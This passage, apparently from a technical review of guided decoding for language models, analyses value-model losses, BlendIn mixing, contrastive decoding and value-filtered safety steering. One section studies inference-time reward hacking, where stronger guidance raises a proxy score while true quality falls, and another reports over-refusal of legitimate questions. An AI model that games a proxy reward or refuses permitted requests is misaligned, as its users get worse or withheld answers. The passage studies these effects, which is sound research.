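A learned value model avoids full-answer scores for prefixes, but its training data usually contain only one reward per answer. Hu and colleagues compare two ways to turn that reward R into values V₁ to V_T for an answer's T prefixes. The token-level value-matching loss, TVL, penalises each prediction separately:

TVL = (1/T) Σ_t (V_t − R)²

The aggregate value-matching loss, AVL, penalises only their average:

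AVL = [(1/T) Σ_t V_t − R]²

If the reward is 4 and the model predicts 2, 5 and 5 for three prefixes, TVL is (4 + 1 + 1)/3, or 2. AVL is zero because the predictions average 4.

Hu and colleagues object that TVL gives every prefix of an answer the same target, regardless of how much each token contributed. This is not a fault in principle, because many answers can share a prefix, and the prediction with the lowest squared error is their average reward. Mudgal and colleagues use this reasoning to prove that, under certain conditions, the same kind of loss leads to V if the base model wrote the training answers.

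SIA's training doesn't meet that condition. Its answers, about 117,000 in total, come from existing datasets, and 17 other models wrote many of them. TVL therefore learns how well those models' answers tend to turn out. Long prefixes also rarely occur in more than one answer, so there is little to average. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the TVL model's predictions varied over the first few tokens and then became almost constant, which makes them nearly useless for choosing between candidates after that.

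AVL lets the values vary much more, but it doesn't determine them. Predictions of 4, 4 and 4 have the same loss as 2, 5 and 5, or even 12, 0 and 0. Rashid and colleagues' objection to full-answer reward models applies here too, because many different sets of prefix scores fit the same final reward.

To check that the variation was meaningful, Hu and colleagues inserted the phrase "Banana elephant purple." into answers. When the phrase appeared halfway through, the AVL model for Qwen3-1.7B scored its tokens 4.8 standard deviations below the rest on one dataset, compared with 1.3 for the TVL model. When it appeared at the very start, the drop was larger for TVL (5.2) than for AVL (2.1).

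The test shows that AVL responds to bad text wherever it occurs, but not that it predicts the final score. If nonsense permanently lowers an answer's quality, the value should stay low after the nonsense ends, yet a model does better on the test if its scores recover. AVL may therefore have learned something closer to the local quality of the text. That could still be useful for choosing the next token, even though it isn't the value in the theory.

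### How the scores compare

Hu and colleagues compared both losses with ARGS and Transfer Q, applying guidance at every token. They used the same base models, requests and reward model for evaluation as in their comparison of gates.

| Base model and requests | No guidance | ARGS | Transfer Q | Value model, TVL | Value model, AVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmful | −6.47 | −3.51 | −4.52 | 12.99 | 16.25 |
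| Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary | 1.81 | −9.57 | −2.94 | 3.13 | 5.53 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, harmful | −21.17 | −17.34 | −18.38 | −6.37 | −3.78 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ordinary | −17.96 | −18.05 | −18.72 | −12.43 | −8.52 |

Every method did better than the base model on harmful requests. But on ordinary instructions, ARGS and Transfer Q lowered Qwen's score, ARGS by more than 11 points, while both learned value models raised it.

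Some of the learned models' advantage may come from better supervision. They were trained on scores from an 8-billion-parameter reward model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, while ARGS and Transfer Q used smaller models from the series, such as the 1.7-billion-parameter version for Qwen. The evaluating model, which Hu and colleagues call independent, was another 8-billion-parameter member of the series. All the guides were connected to the series, so shared preferences can't fully explain the gap, but the learned models may have been closer to the evaluator. GPT-4o rated other SIA results but not ARGS or Transfer Q.

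Other comparisons rank the methods differently. In Rashid and colleagues' summarisation test, controlled decoding scored 0.32, well below the 1.57 for ARGS, although only controlled decoding learns prefix values. Training a scorer on prefixes therefore does not guarantee better guidance. The training data, the size of the scorer and the task all seem to matter, and new methods tend to score best in the papers that introduce them.

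### When stronger guidance lowers quality

Even a score designed for prefixes is only an estimate, and giving it more weight in decoding also gives its errors more influence. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines over-optimisation as the point where a guide's score keeps rising while real quality stalls and then falls. The survey finds this both in training and in methods that select among a model's outputs.

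For a tilt, the condition is simple. If q is the true quality and r is the guide's score, the effect of slightly more strength is

d E_T[q] / dw = Cov_T(q, r)

Increasing w raises average quality as long as quality q and score r have positive covariance under the current tilted distribution T. As w increases, T concentrates on the options with the highest scores. If those scores are high because of errors, the covariance turns negative and increasing w further lowers quality.

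Suppose the guide correctly scores "21", "So" and "17" at 0, 0.6 and 1. But it scores a fourth opening, "Great", at 1.5, even though "Great" leads to a correct answer only 10% of the time. The base model gives "Great" a probability of 0.01, and the other three keep their relative probabilities.

| Strength w | Guide's average score | Expected true score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
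| 5 | 1.11 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.44 | 0.21 |

The guide nearly doubles the chance of a correct answer at w = 3, but at w = 10 it makes the result much worse than no guidance, because "Great" has become the most likely token. The guide's own score does not indicate this decline.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study the same pattern in best-of-n selection, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. The larger n is, the more likely it is that the winner's score is an overestimate. They prove that, under conditions that best-of-n meets, true quality can do one of four things as selection gets stronger: rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Over-optimisation is therefore common but not certain, and a guide that is wrong from the start does harm at any strength.

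The theorem does not directly cover token-level guidance, for which there is less direct evidence. Khanov and colleagues found that ARGS's average reward rose with w up to a point and then fell. They suggest that strong guidance favours short-term rewards. The decline more likely comes from the mismatch between prefix scores and final rewards than from over-optimisation, because the same reward model guided the decoding and scored the answers, so over-optimisation would have kept the score rising.

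SIA's results fit over-optimisation better. Quality sometimes fell when every token was strongly guided. As guidance strength rose from 0.5 to 4, the entropy of the guided distribution kept falling, even where quality had levelled off or dropped. Hu and colleagues suggest that the guidance had sharpened the distribution without improving the content. They don't compare quality with the value model's own score, so over-optimisation is plausible but not confirmed.

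### Proposed remedies

The most direct remedy is to choose the strength using a better measure of quality than the guide's score. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune uses a set of answers with both proxy and true scores to find the strength at which true quality peaks. The search is easy because true quality changes direction at most once as the strength increases. In their experiments, HedgeTune reduced over-optimisation with little extra computation. However, it needs some true scores, and the best strength may change with the task. Mudgal and colleagues take the cruder precaution of considering only KL divergences below 10, beyond which they say the guided model shows clear signs of overfitting.

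A developer can also avoid applying guidance to unlikely tokens, where estimates are least reliable. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* scores each token by the ratio of its probability after preference tuning to its probability before. Choosing the highest ratio at every step usually produced degenerate text, so the method considers only tokens that are plausible under the tuned model. *SyRuP* (2026) uses a similar restriction to improve obedience to system prompts. It adds a learned token reward, and a contrast between the given prompt and a neutral one, only to tokens that are already plausible under the base model. In the example above, excluding tokens with a base probability below 0.02 would remove "Great" and fully solve the problem.

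Another approach is to improve the reward model where its errors matter most. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the damage depends on the reward model's accuracy among the best answers, not on its average accuracy. The paper is about training, but the covariance formula gives the same result for decoding, since a strong tilt puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring candidates. Khanov and colleagues' reward model, for example, picked the preferred answer in 74.58% of held-out pairs. That figure averages over easy and hard pairs, so it doesn't measure how often the model's top-scoring token is wrong.

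## Weighing the guide by confidence and agreement

Reward and value models require training, and strong guidance magnifies their errors. When the guide is a language model, a decoder can evaluate its suggestions with less computation by using probabilities the two models already produce. These probabilities provide measures of the guide's confidence, the base model's probability for the guide's token, and the difference between the two distributions. BlendIn, which Gan and colleagues developed after their study of nudging, uses confidence and agreement to determine how much of the guide's distribution to mix into the base model's.

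### What the probabilities can and can't show

At one step in the basketball problem, the model adds 39 girls and four boys. Suppose the base model gives the right total, "43", a probability of 0.35 and the wrong total, "33", a probability of 0.30, with the rest spread over many less likely tokens. The table shows three possible guides for this step.

| Guide | "43" | "33" | Guide's top-1 probability | Base model's support for the guide's token | Divergence |
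|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, leans wrong | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.002 |
| Sure and wrong | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Sure and right | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.18 |

The last column is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of KL divergence. It compares the base distribution P and the guide's distribution G with their average, M:

JS(P, G) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(G‖M)

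It is zero for identical distributions and can't exceed ln 2, about 0.69. (The figures in the table treat all the other tokens as one.)

The two sure guides are equally confident and have nearly the same support and divergence, but one corrects the sum and the other makes it wrong. None of these signals depends on the right answer, so they can separate good suggestions from bad ones only if confident or well-supported tokens tend to be better over many positions.

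Agreement between the models is stronger evidence that a token is right when they make different mistakes. Suppose each model picks the right token 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the same ten wrong tokens. They agree on the right token 49% of the time and on a wrong one 0.9% of the time, so a token they agree on is right 98% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, they always agree, and the token is right only 70% of the time. Models trained on similar text probably fall in between.

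Complete agreement also does little to help choose interventions, because if both models have the same top token, greedy decoding outputs that token with or without the guide. The informative cases are those where the guide's top token ranks second or third in the base model.

### The plausibility filter

The simplest use of the base model's support is to refuse any token that has too little of it. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, keep only the tokens that satisfy

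P(v) ≥ ρ × max P

where ρ is a fraction, 0.1 in their experiments. Their method writes with a large model, which they call the expert, and uses a small one, the amateur, as an example of what to avoid. Among the tokens that pass the filter, it favours those with the highest ratio of expert to amateur probability.

Without the filter, this ratio can favour absurd tokens. In a passage about Barack Obama's birthplace, the expert assigned the fragment "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹, and the amateur assigned it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Both probabilities were close to zero, but their ratio was the highest of any token's, well above that of the correct continuation, "1961".

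The ratio also penalises tokens that both models correctly predict with high confidence. After "unic", each gives "orn" a probability close to 0.99, so the ratio is almost exactly 1 and many bad continuations score higher. The filter prevents this error when the expert is nearly certain. If the expert's top token has a probability above 1/(1 + ρ), or 0.91 for ρ = 0.1, every other token falls below the filter's threshold of ρ times that probability, and the expert's choice stands whatever the amateur predicts.

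Human judges who had a preference chose contrastive decoding as more coherent 2.6 times as often as they chose nucleus sampling, a common method. That result is for the whole method, so it doesn't measure how much the filter contributes.

In the addition example, the filter requires a probability of at least 0.035. Both "43" and "33" pass, so the filter doesn't block the wrong total. If the base model were confidently wrong, with "33" at 0.97 and "43" at 0.03, the filter would remove the right total and make correction impossible. The filter protects against tokens that make no sense in context, but it often misses harmful tokens because they are plausible.

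*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes a version that applies the same filter to logits and sets the strength of the contrast separately:

z′ = (1 + β) z_expert − β z_amateur

The expert's probabilities then also affect how the surviving tokens are ranked. Suppose the expert gives two tokens probabilities of 0.35 and 0.30, and the amateur gives them 0.35 and 0.10. The pure ratio is 1 for the first token and 3 for the second, so the second ranks higher. With the separate strength β, the second token ranks higher only if β exceeds ln(0.35/0.30)/ln 3, about 0.14.

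### Setting strength from divergence

A fixed guidance strength rarely suits every task. Dong and colleagues amplify the difference between two system prompts. Raising their multiplier from 1 to 2 lowered strict instruction-following accuracy by 3.6 to 7.6 points for all five models, but gave all five their best main score on a test of adopting personas.

The same strength can help with some questions and hurt with others within a task. When Llama-3.1-8B had to act as a specialist and refuse questions outside its field, a multiplier of 2 raised its refusals of ordinary off-topic questions from 18% to 81%, but also cut its acceptance of legitimate questions from 99% to 44%. This drop, in Dong and colleagues' own results, contradicts their statement that acceptance stays stable.

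Xia and Deng (2026), in *SDA*, let divergence control part of their method. They run one model twice, with and without an alignment instruction, and amplify the difference between the two sets of log-probabilities. The divergence between the two distributions then sets the sampling temperature:

T = T₀ × 0.5^(JS/σ)

Here T₀ is the starting temperature and σ controls the sensitivity. A larger divergence lowers the temperature, so sampling picks the top token more often. For the three guides in the table, with T₀ = 1 and an invented σ of 0.1, the temperature is 0.98 for the unsure guide, 0.30 for the sure and right one, and 0.24 for the sure and wrong one, so the formula sharpens the distribution most for the harmful guide.

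Temperature can't change which token ranks first, so it has no effect under greedy decoding. Amplification can change the ranking, but in SDA its strength depends on an outside scorer rather than on divergence. Xia and Deng have GPT-4.1 score a first answer from 1 to 100, then convert the score into a factor that sets how strongly to correct the answer. The factor is 0 for a perfect answer and 0.46 for a score of 50.

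SDA's reported average gains across eight models are 64.4% in helpfulness, 30% in honesty and 11.5% in harmlessness. These are net win rates, the share of comparisons won minus the share lost. The helpfulness and honesty figures exclude gibberish answers, and fall to 61.2% and 28.4% when those are included. GPT-4.1 also judged the answers, so the method may be partly fitted to how GPT-4.1 scores them. For Vicuna-7B on one set of harmful questions, SDA lost more harmlessness comparisons than it won, by 8.6 percentage points.

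Tying strength to divergence has a more general problem. Strength hardly matters when the two distributions are nearly the same, because guidance has little to change, but even moderate guidance has a large effect when they differ a lot. Raising the strength with the divergence therefore makes guidance strongest where a mistake would already do the most harm.

### BlendIn's rule

BlendIn has the same trigger as nudging, with a threshold of 0.4. When the base model's top-1 probability falls below it, the guide computes its own distribution G, and the decoder mixes the two:

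P_mix(v) = λ G(v) + (1 − λ) P(v)

The decoder adds the token with the highest mixed probability to the answer, then repeats the process. The weight λ is the guide's share of the mixture. A developer can fix it, but by default a formula recalculates it at each position. The weight rises when the guide is confident and the base model is not, and an agreement bonus raises it further when the two models support the same token.

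BlendIn works with the 100 most likely tokens from each model. When the models come from different families, it mixes the tokens they share, on average about half or more, and rescales the result. In BlendIn the guide supplies one token at a time, while in nudging it supplies whole words. On 50 programming prompts, *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* found that BlendIn took 2.8 times as long to run as the base model, and nudging took 7.0 times as long.

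BlendIn averages the two models' probabilities, whereas a tilt multiplies them. Suppose the base model gives a token 0.0001 and the guide gives it 0.90. The product is tiny, so the low base probability can effectively rule the token out. An equal mixture gives the token 0.45, which is usually the highest probability. BlendIn has no plausibility filter to exclude such tokens, apart from the requirement that they be among those the models share.

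### Two guides, two outcomes

In the addition example, the base model's top-1 probability is 0.35, so guidance begins. The low-confidence guide, whose top token is wrong, gets a weight of 0.54. The mixture gives "43" a probability of 0.54 × 0.34 + 0.46 × 0.35, or 0.345, and "33" a probability of 0.54 × 0.36 + 0.46 × 0.30, or 0.332, so "43", the correct total, stays the most likely token. Replacement would have produced "33", the guide's top token.

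The confident but wrong guide gets a weight of 0.75. The combined probability of "43" is then 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.125, and that of "33" is 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.75. The wrong total, "33", is six times as likely as "43", and the formula has given this guide more weight than the harmless one.

The exact weights matter surprisingly little here. The guide's token overtakes the base model's when

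λ > base lead / (base lead + guide lead)

where each lead is the gap between a model's own favourite and the other model's. The base model's lead is 0.05. Against the unsure guide, whose lead is 0.02, the wrong total needs a weight above 0.71. Against the sure guide, whose lead is 0.85, a weight of 0.06 is enough. An equal mixture at every position would have produced the same two outcomes, so the protection in the first case comes from averaging, not from the confidence formula.

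This also limits how different BlendIn can be from nudging. The trigger guarantees that the base model's lead is below 0.4, so if the guide's lead is 0.85, any weight above 0.32 selects the guide's token, just as replacement would. The two methods can choose different tokens only where the guide also has fairly low confidence.

Occasionally the mixture picks a token that neither model ranked first. Suppose the base model gives "so" 0.35 and "then" 0.30, while the guide gives "thus" 0.40 and "then" 0.35, and each gives the other's top token zero probability. An equal mixture gives "then" 0.325, ahead of "thus" at 0.20 and "so" at 0.175. Such a compromise is often sensible for connecting words, but less so for digits in a sum.

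### When confidence measures quality

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, tokens it gives a probability of 0.90 are right 90% of the time. With a calibrated guide, the error in the second case would be rare. The guide gave "43" a probability of 0.05, so "43" should be the right total at only one in twenty such positions. Deferring to the guide would help overall, even though it fails here.

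If the guide is overconfident, the weight formula compounds the error by giving the largest weights to the most exaggerated probabilities. Confidence is also easy to change without retraining the model. Li and colleagues, for example, run their GPT-2 amateur at a temperature of 0.5, which sharpens its distribution but does not change the ranking of tokens.

The same temperature would reverse the result of the first worked case. Suppose the unsure guide spreads its remaining 0.30 over ten tokens. A temperature of 0.5 raises its probability for "43" from 0.34 to 0.45 and for "33" from 0.36 to 0.51. Even if the weight stayed at 0.54, the mixture would give "33" 0.413 and "43" 0.407. It would then favor the wrong total, "33", although the change in temperature adds no information about the sum.

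Preference tuning can make aligned guides overconfident. Its target is the exponential tilt described in the previous section, which multiplies the probability of rewarded text by exp(r/β). Suppose a calibrated model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the more likely one gets a reward 1 higher than the other, and β = 0.5. The tilt multiplies the likelier token's odds by e², about 7.4, which raises its probability to 0.92. If the reward reflects tone or format rather than correctness, the token is still right only 60% of the time.

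This argument explains how tuning can damage calibration but doesn't establish how much it does so in any given guide. In the Phi-4 report's main example, GPT-4o gave "product" a higher probability than the word that made a correct solution likely, but one token in one solution is weak evidence about its calibration in general.

A low probability can also be misleading. If a guide splits its probability among connectives such as "So" and "Thus", its top-1 probability is low, although only the wording is uncertain. BlendIn treats the top-1 probability as the guide's confidence, so it would give this guide a low weight even though its suggestion is safe.

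A developer could use the rollouts described earlier to check whether a particular guide's interventions help more when its confidence is higher. They would group the interventions by the guide's top-1 probability and estimate each group's average effect on the final score. Gan and colleagues evaluate BlendIn by its final scores, which can't show whether the better tokens received its large weights.

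### Gains on 100 questions, almost none on full tests

Gan and colleagues first compared BlendIn with nudging on samples of 100 questions each from grade-school maths, TruthfulQA and XSTest, using six pairs of models. BlendIn did better in ten of the 18 comparisons and equally well in the other eight. In total, it gained 28 answers out of 1,800, or about 1.6 per hundred.

The abstract of the published version, from July 2026, claims "up to 50% performance improvement on challenging model pairs". The largest gain is from 0.10 to 0.15 on XSTest, which is five more answers out of 100. It came from the Llama guide with the Gemma base model, a pair that the paper elsewhere describes as having few interventions and good results under nudging. A reported 33% gain for the Qwen guide with the Llama base model is a change from 0.03 to 0.04, or one more answer.

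They also ran three of the pairs on the full test sets.

| Test, guide and base model | Nudging, 100 questions | BlendIn, 100 questions | Nudging, full test | BlendIn, full test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: Qwen, Llama | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Maths: Llama, Gemma | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Maths: Qwen, Gemma | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TruthfulQA: Qwen, Llama | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
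| TruthfulQA: Llama, Gemma | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| TruthfulQA: Qwen, Gemma | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| XSTest: Qwen, Llama | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| XSTest: Llama, Gemma | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| XSTest: Qwen, Gemma | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

The gains almost disappear, with BlendIn scoring one or two points higher in three rows and the same in the other six. The pair behind the 50% claim scores 0.90 with and without blending. Chance could easily produce gains of a few answers on 100 questions, and Gan and colleagues acknowledge that the full-test improvements are modest and not consistently significant.

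They attribute the small size partly to guides of limited ability and recommend tuning the weight for each task. The arithmetic of the mixture suggests another reason, which is that BlendIn and nudging produce mostly the same tokens if the guide is usually confident when it intervenes.

Blending also fails to undo much of the damage from a bad guide. On the TruthfulQA sample, nudging had lowered the Llama base model's score from 0.58 to 0.48 with the Qwen guide and to 0.45 with the Gemma guide. BlendIn raised both scores to 0.50, so the base model still did better without a guide.

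### Figures that conflict

Some of BlendIn's reported scores are inconsistent, which makes even the small gains uncertain. With the Qwen guide, the Llama base model and default settings, it scores 0.29 on the full maths test in the main comparison but 0.12 in a study of how sensitive it is to its settings. On TruthfulQA, the corresponding scores are 0.47 and 0.30. Decoding was greedy, so random sampling can't explain gaps this large, and Gan and colleagues don't explain them.

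In the sensitivity study, the default trigger threshold of 0.4 gives 0.12 on maths, while thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 give 0.25 and 0.32. A real dip at exactly the default value is possible, but an error in that run seems more likely. Gan and colleagues nevertheless describe the default settings as reasonable without tuning.

The study also compares fixed weights with the default formula, which weights the guide by confidence. On maths, fixed weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 score 0.23, 0.28 and 0.12. The 0.5 weight is far better than the formula if the formula's correct score is 0.12, and 0.01 worse if it is 0.29. On TruthfulQA, a fixed weight of 0.3 scores 0.47, the same as the higher of the two figures for the formula. Neither set of results is good evidence that the formula improves on a well-chosen fixed weight.

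The XSTest scores differ even more, with the Qwen and Llama pair scoring 0.04 on the sample and 0.54 on the full test. The confidence intervals for the full test imply about 250 prompts, while *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* counts 450 for the same benchmark, so the full run may have left some out. That can't explain the gap, because even if the pair had failed all 200 other prompts, its overall score would be 0.30, and a random sample of 100 should contain about 30 successes rather than the four observed.

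A change in scoring is the more likely cause, as it is for the Llama and Gemma pair. On the sample, the 1-billion-parameter Llama guide scored 0.94 alone, but the tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which Gan and colleagues include as an upper bound, scored 0.15. The larger tuned model is unlikely to be so much worse at the same task, so the two scores probably measure different things.

One of the larger gains also disappears in a later comparison. BlendIn scores 0.14 on XSTest in the main results with a Gemma guide and Gemma base model, a 40% improvement on nudging's 0.10. In the later comparison, on what appears to be the same sample, it scores 0.10 for that pair.

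### Later tests on specialised models

The same researchers tested BlendIn again in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, this time on base models trained for programming, maths and medicine. They paired each base model with guides from its own family to give token-level methods favourable conditions.

| Safety measure | Base alone | Nudging | BlendIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code (lower is better) | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
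| XSTest, maths model (higher is better) | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Refusal of unsafe medical questions (higher is better) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

To two decimal places, BlendIn made no difference in any of the three fields. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* argues that a trigger based on uncertainty misses harmful text that a specialised model writes confidently, such as working malware. Nudging has the same limitation because it relies on the same kind of trigger, but it did slightly better than BlendIn in each field, so the trigger can't be the only reason BlendIn made no difference. Perhaps mixing sometimes kept the base model's token where the guide would have started a refusal. The differences are small, and the medical model had almost no room to improve.

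The paper's own method, CREST, uses the base model's hidden state instead of its confidence to decide when to steer. It lets the base model write up to 15 tokens, then compares the hidden state with a direction that separates the model's safe answers from its unsafe ones. If the state looks unsafe, CREST steers the next 50 tokens towards safety. The rate of insecure code fell from 0.18 to 0.14. A looser threshold for steering lowered the rate to 0.10 but cut the share of programming problems solved from about 23% to 5%.

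### A hard filter on the same signals

Confidence and agreement can also determine whether a guide's token is accepted outright. Gan and colleagues tried a filter that accepts the token only if it is among the base model's top k tokens and the guide's top-1 probability exceeds the base model's. On the 100-question samples, the filter mostly did worse than nudging.

| Test, guide and base model | Nudging | Filter | BlendIn |
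|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: Llama, Llama | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Maths: Gemma, Gemma | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Maths: Qwen, Llama | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| TruthfulQA: Llama, Llama | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| TruthfulQA: Gemma, Gemma | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| TruthfulQA: Qwen, Llama | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.50 |

On XSTest, the filter and nudging were within two answers of each other for all three pairs.

In the addition example, the filter would accept "33" from both guides that prefer it. Even the unsure guide passes the confidence test, at 0.36 against a threshold of 0.35, and "33" is the base model's second choice. The filter also rejects useful words that the base model would rarely write, such as the openings that lead it to show its working. That may be why the filter lost so much on maths.

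The TruthfulQA results are stranger. The Llama base model scored 0.58 with none of the Qwen guide's suggestions, 0.48 with all of them, and 0.22 with only some of them. A partly guided answer can be worse than a fully guided or unguided one if the guide's tokens make sense only as a sequence and the filter breaks up that sequence.

Gan and colleagues conclude that discrete acceptance rules are insufficient and that soft mixing is needed. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because BlendIn under greedy decoding also writes a single token at each position. It either accepts the guide's top token or keeps the base model's, unless a compromise token has the highest mixed probability. If each model gives the other's top token zero probability, an equal mixture accepts the guide's token exactly when the guide's top-1 probability is higher than the base model's, which is the same confidence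 test the filter uses.

The filter's poor results are therefore evidence against its particular conditions, especially the top-k requirement, but not against hard decisions in general. Soft mixing could be tested by keeping BlendIn's weight formula and trigger but outputting the guide's token whenever the weight exceeds one half. If BlendIn still did better than this version, its advantage would come from the mixing.

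## Rejecting tokens and limiting needless changes

A hard filter can also reject tokens by their estimated value, rather than by confidence and agreement. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) uses such a filter to make answers safer. Its guide only rejects tokens that the base model has drawn and never proposes its own, which makes it possible to limit how often it changes an answer that was already safe. Rollback instead lets the model write a passage before a checker reads it, and the decoder rewinds if the passage is harmful.

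### Filtering by value

Here a safe answer scores 1 and an unsafe one 0, so value means the probability of a safe ending. The filter removes every token that would bring the value below a threshold c:

P_c(v) ∝ P(v) if V(s + v) ≥ c, and P_c(v) = 0 otherwise

The surviving tokens keep their relative probabilities. The resulting distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the base model of any distribution that avoids the rejected tokens. In the basketball example, where the score is correctness instead of safety, a threshold of 0.5 removes "21". That leaves "So" at 0.60 and "17" at 0.40, and raises the expected score from 0.38 to 0.76.

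The decoder applies the rule by drawing tokens and testing them:

1. The base model draws one token. If the estimated value with that token is at least c, the token joins the answer.
2. If it fails, the base model draws 39 more, and the first one that passes joins the answer.
3. If all 40 fail, the decoder takes the one with the highest estimated value.

With exact values, the fallback in step 3 would rarely matter. A prefix's value is the average of the values one token later, so a prefix at or above c always has at least one acceptable next token. The decoder could still fail to draw one. If the acceptable tokens have a total probability of 0.05, 40 draws miss them all 13% of the time.

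In the tests, the fallback occurred in at most about 5% of answers at moderate thresholds, but in 68% at the strictest setting on one dataset. Drawing 80 candidates instead of 10 in that case didn't help, so the cause was probably low estimates for nearly every token rather than an unlucky sample.

The estimates come from a three-layer probe on the base model's hidden state. Einbinder and colleagues trained it on the base model's answers to 5,000 prompts, with 16 or 24 answers per prompt. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled each answer safe or unsafe.

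### A limit on needless changes

An intervention is unnecessary if the base model's answer would have been safe without it. The filter keeps every draw that passes, so it changes an answer only if the value falls below c at some token. For exact values, Einbinder and colleagues prove that

P(V falls below c at some point | the answer is safe) ≤ [c / (1 − c)] × E[(1 − p)/p | the answer is safe]

where p is the probability that the base model answers a given prompt safely.

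If every prompt is 90% safe, (1 − p)/p is 1/9. A threshold of 0.3 then gives a bound of 0.43/9, or about 4.8%, and a threshold of 0.5 gives about 11%. At 0.9 the bound is 100%, which gives no information.

Counting answers gives the same figure. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are safe and 100 are unsafe. When an answer's value first falls below 0.3, it has less than a 30% chance of ending safely, so on average over 70% of the answers that fall below 0.3 will end unsafely. Only 100 answers end unsafely, so at most about 143 can have fallen below 0.3. At most 43 of those are safe, which is 4.8% of the 900 safe answers.

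The prompts don't have to be equally safe. Safer prompts produce more of the safe answers, and this weighting reduces the expectation to the overall unsafe share divided by the overall safe share. In the paper's three datasets, the base model's answers were safe 84%, 76% and 86% of the time, so a threshold of 0.3 would give bounds of about 8%, 14% and 7%.

### The proof in steps

The formal proof follows a ratio as the answer grows:

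S_t = [(1 − V_t)/V_t] × [p/(1 − p)]

By Bayes's rule, S_t is the probability of the text so far among unsafe answers divided by its probability among safe ones. It starts at 1 because the value before the first token is p, and rises as the text becomes more typical of unsafe answers.

The first step is to show that, among safe answers, S is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value. Suppose S is 1, p is 0.90, and the base model chooses between two tokens. The first has a probability of 0.8 and raises p to 0.95, and the second has a probability of 0.2 and lowers p to 0.70. Among answers that end safely, the tokens appear 84.4% and 15.6% of the time. S becomes 0.47 after the first token and 3.86 after the second, so its expected next value is 0.844 × 0.47 + 0.156 × 3.86, which is 1 after rounding.

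The second step is Ville's inequality. If a martingale starts at 1 and is never negative, the probability that it ever reaches a level L is at most 1/L. For example, a gambler who starts with £1, makes only fair bets without borrowing, and stops on reaching £21 must still average £1 over many attempts, so the gambler can reach £21 in at most one attempt in 21.

The last step converts the threshold into a level of S. For p = 0.90, a value below 0.3 means S exceeds (0.7/0.3) × 9, or 21, so the probability is at most 1/21, or 4.8%. Averaging over prompts gives the general bound. Ville's inequality covers the whole sequence, so the bound is the same for a 20-token answer as for a 2,000-token one.

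### Why a learned value needs calibration

The proof requires exact probabilities, but a probe gives only estimates. These estimates need not average out correctly from one token to the next, so S is no longer a martingale. Small errors can also accumulate over a long answer. If a safe answer has 300 tokens and each has an independent 0.1% chance of a false dip below c, the filter will change that answer 26% of the time.

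The training method also biases this probe's estimates. Unsafe answers are rare, so the training loss gives them a weight of 0.7 and safe answers 0.3. Those weights alone would turn a true 0.90 probability that an answer is safe into an estimate of 0.79. The measured calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed safety, was between 0.13 and 0.20. The probe was much better at ranking answers, and when given one safe and one unsafe answer, it rated the safe one higher about 95% of the time.

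Einbinder and colleagues restore the limit with conformal calibration, which sets the threshold c from held-out answers. They collect safe answers that the base model wrote without guidance and record the probe's lowest estimate for each. The filter would have changed an answer exactly when that estimate is below c. They choose the highest c at which the filter would have changed at most ⌊(n + 1)α⌋ − 1 of the n answers, where α is the target rate and the brackets mean rounding down.

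With 99 answers and a target of 5%, the filter may change four of them, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest recorded estimate. A new safe answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with those 99. It falls below the threshold in the five lowest places, so the filter changes it 5% of the time.

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves the general theorem behind this. One condition is that the loss moves in only one direction as the threshold changes, which holds here because an answer changed at one value of c is also changed at every higher value. The other is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the held-out answers and the new one must be equally likely. The theorem doesn't require the probe to be accurate, so a probe that output random numbers could meet the same 5% limit, although its filter wouldn't improve safety.

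Calibrating on unguided answers is appropriate here because the base model generates all the text up to the first rejection. Until then, the probe receives the same kind of prefix in use as in calibration.

### What the guarantee averages over

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the guarantee as an average over both the calibration data and the new case, so any one calibration set can give a threshold that changes more than 5% of safe answers. With 99 held-out answers, the true share of safe answers changed has a standard deviation of about two percentage points across calibration sets. With about 860, the number Einbinder and colleagues had for one dataset, the standard deviation is 0.7 points.

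The guarantee also averages over prompts. If 5% of safe answers concern medicines, the filter could change all of those answers and no others, and still meet a 5% limit.

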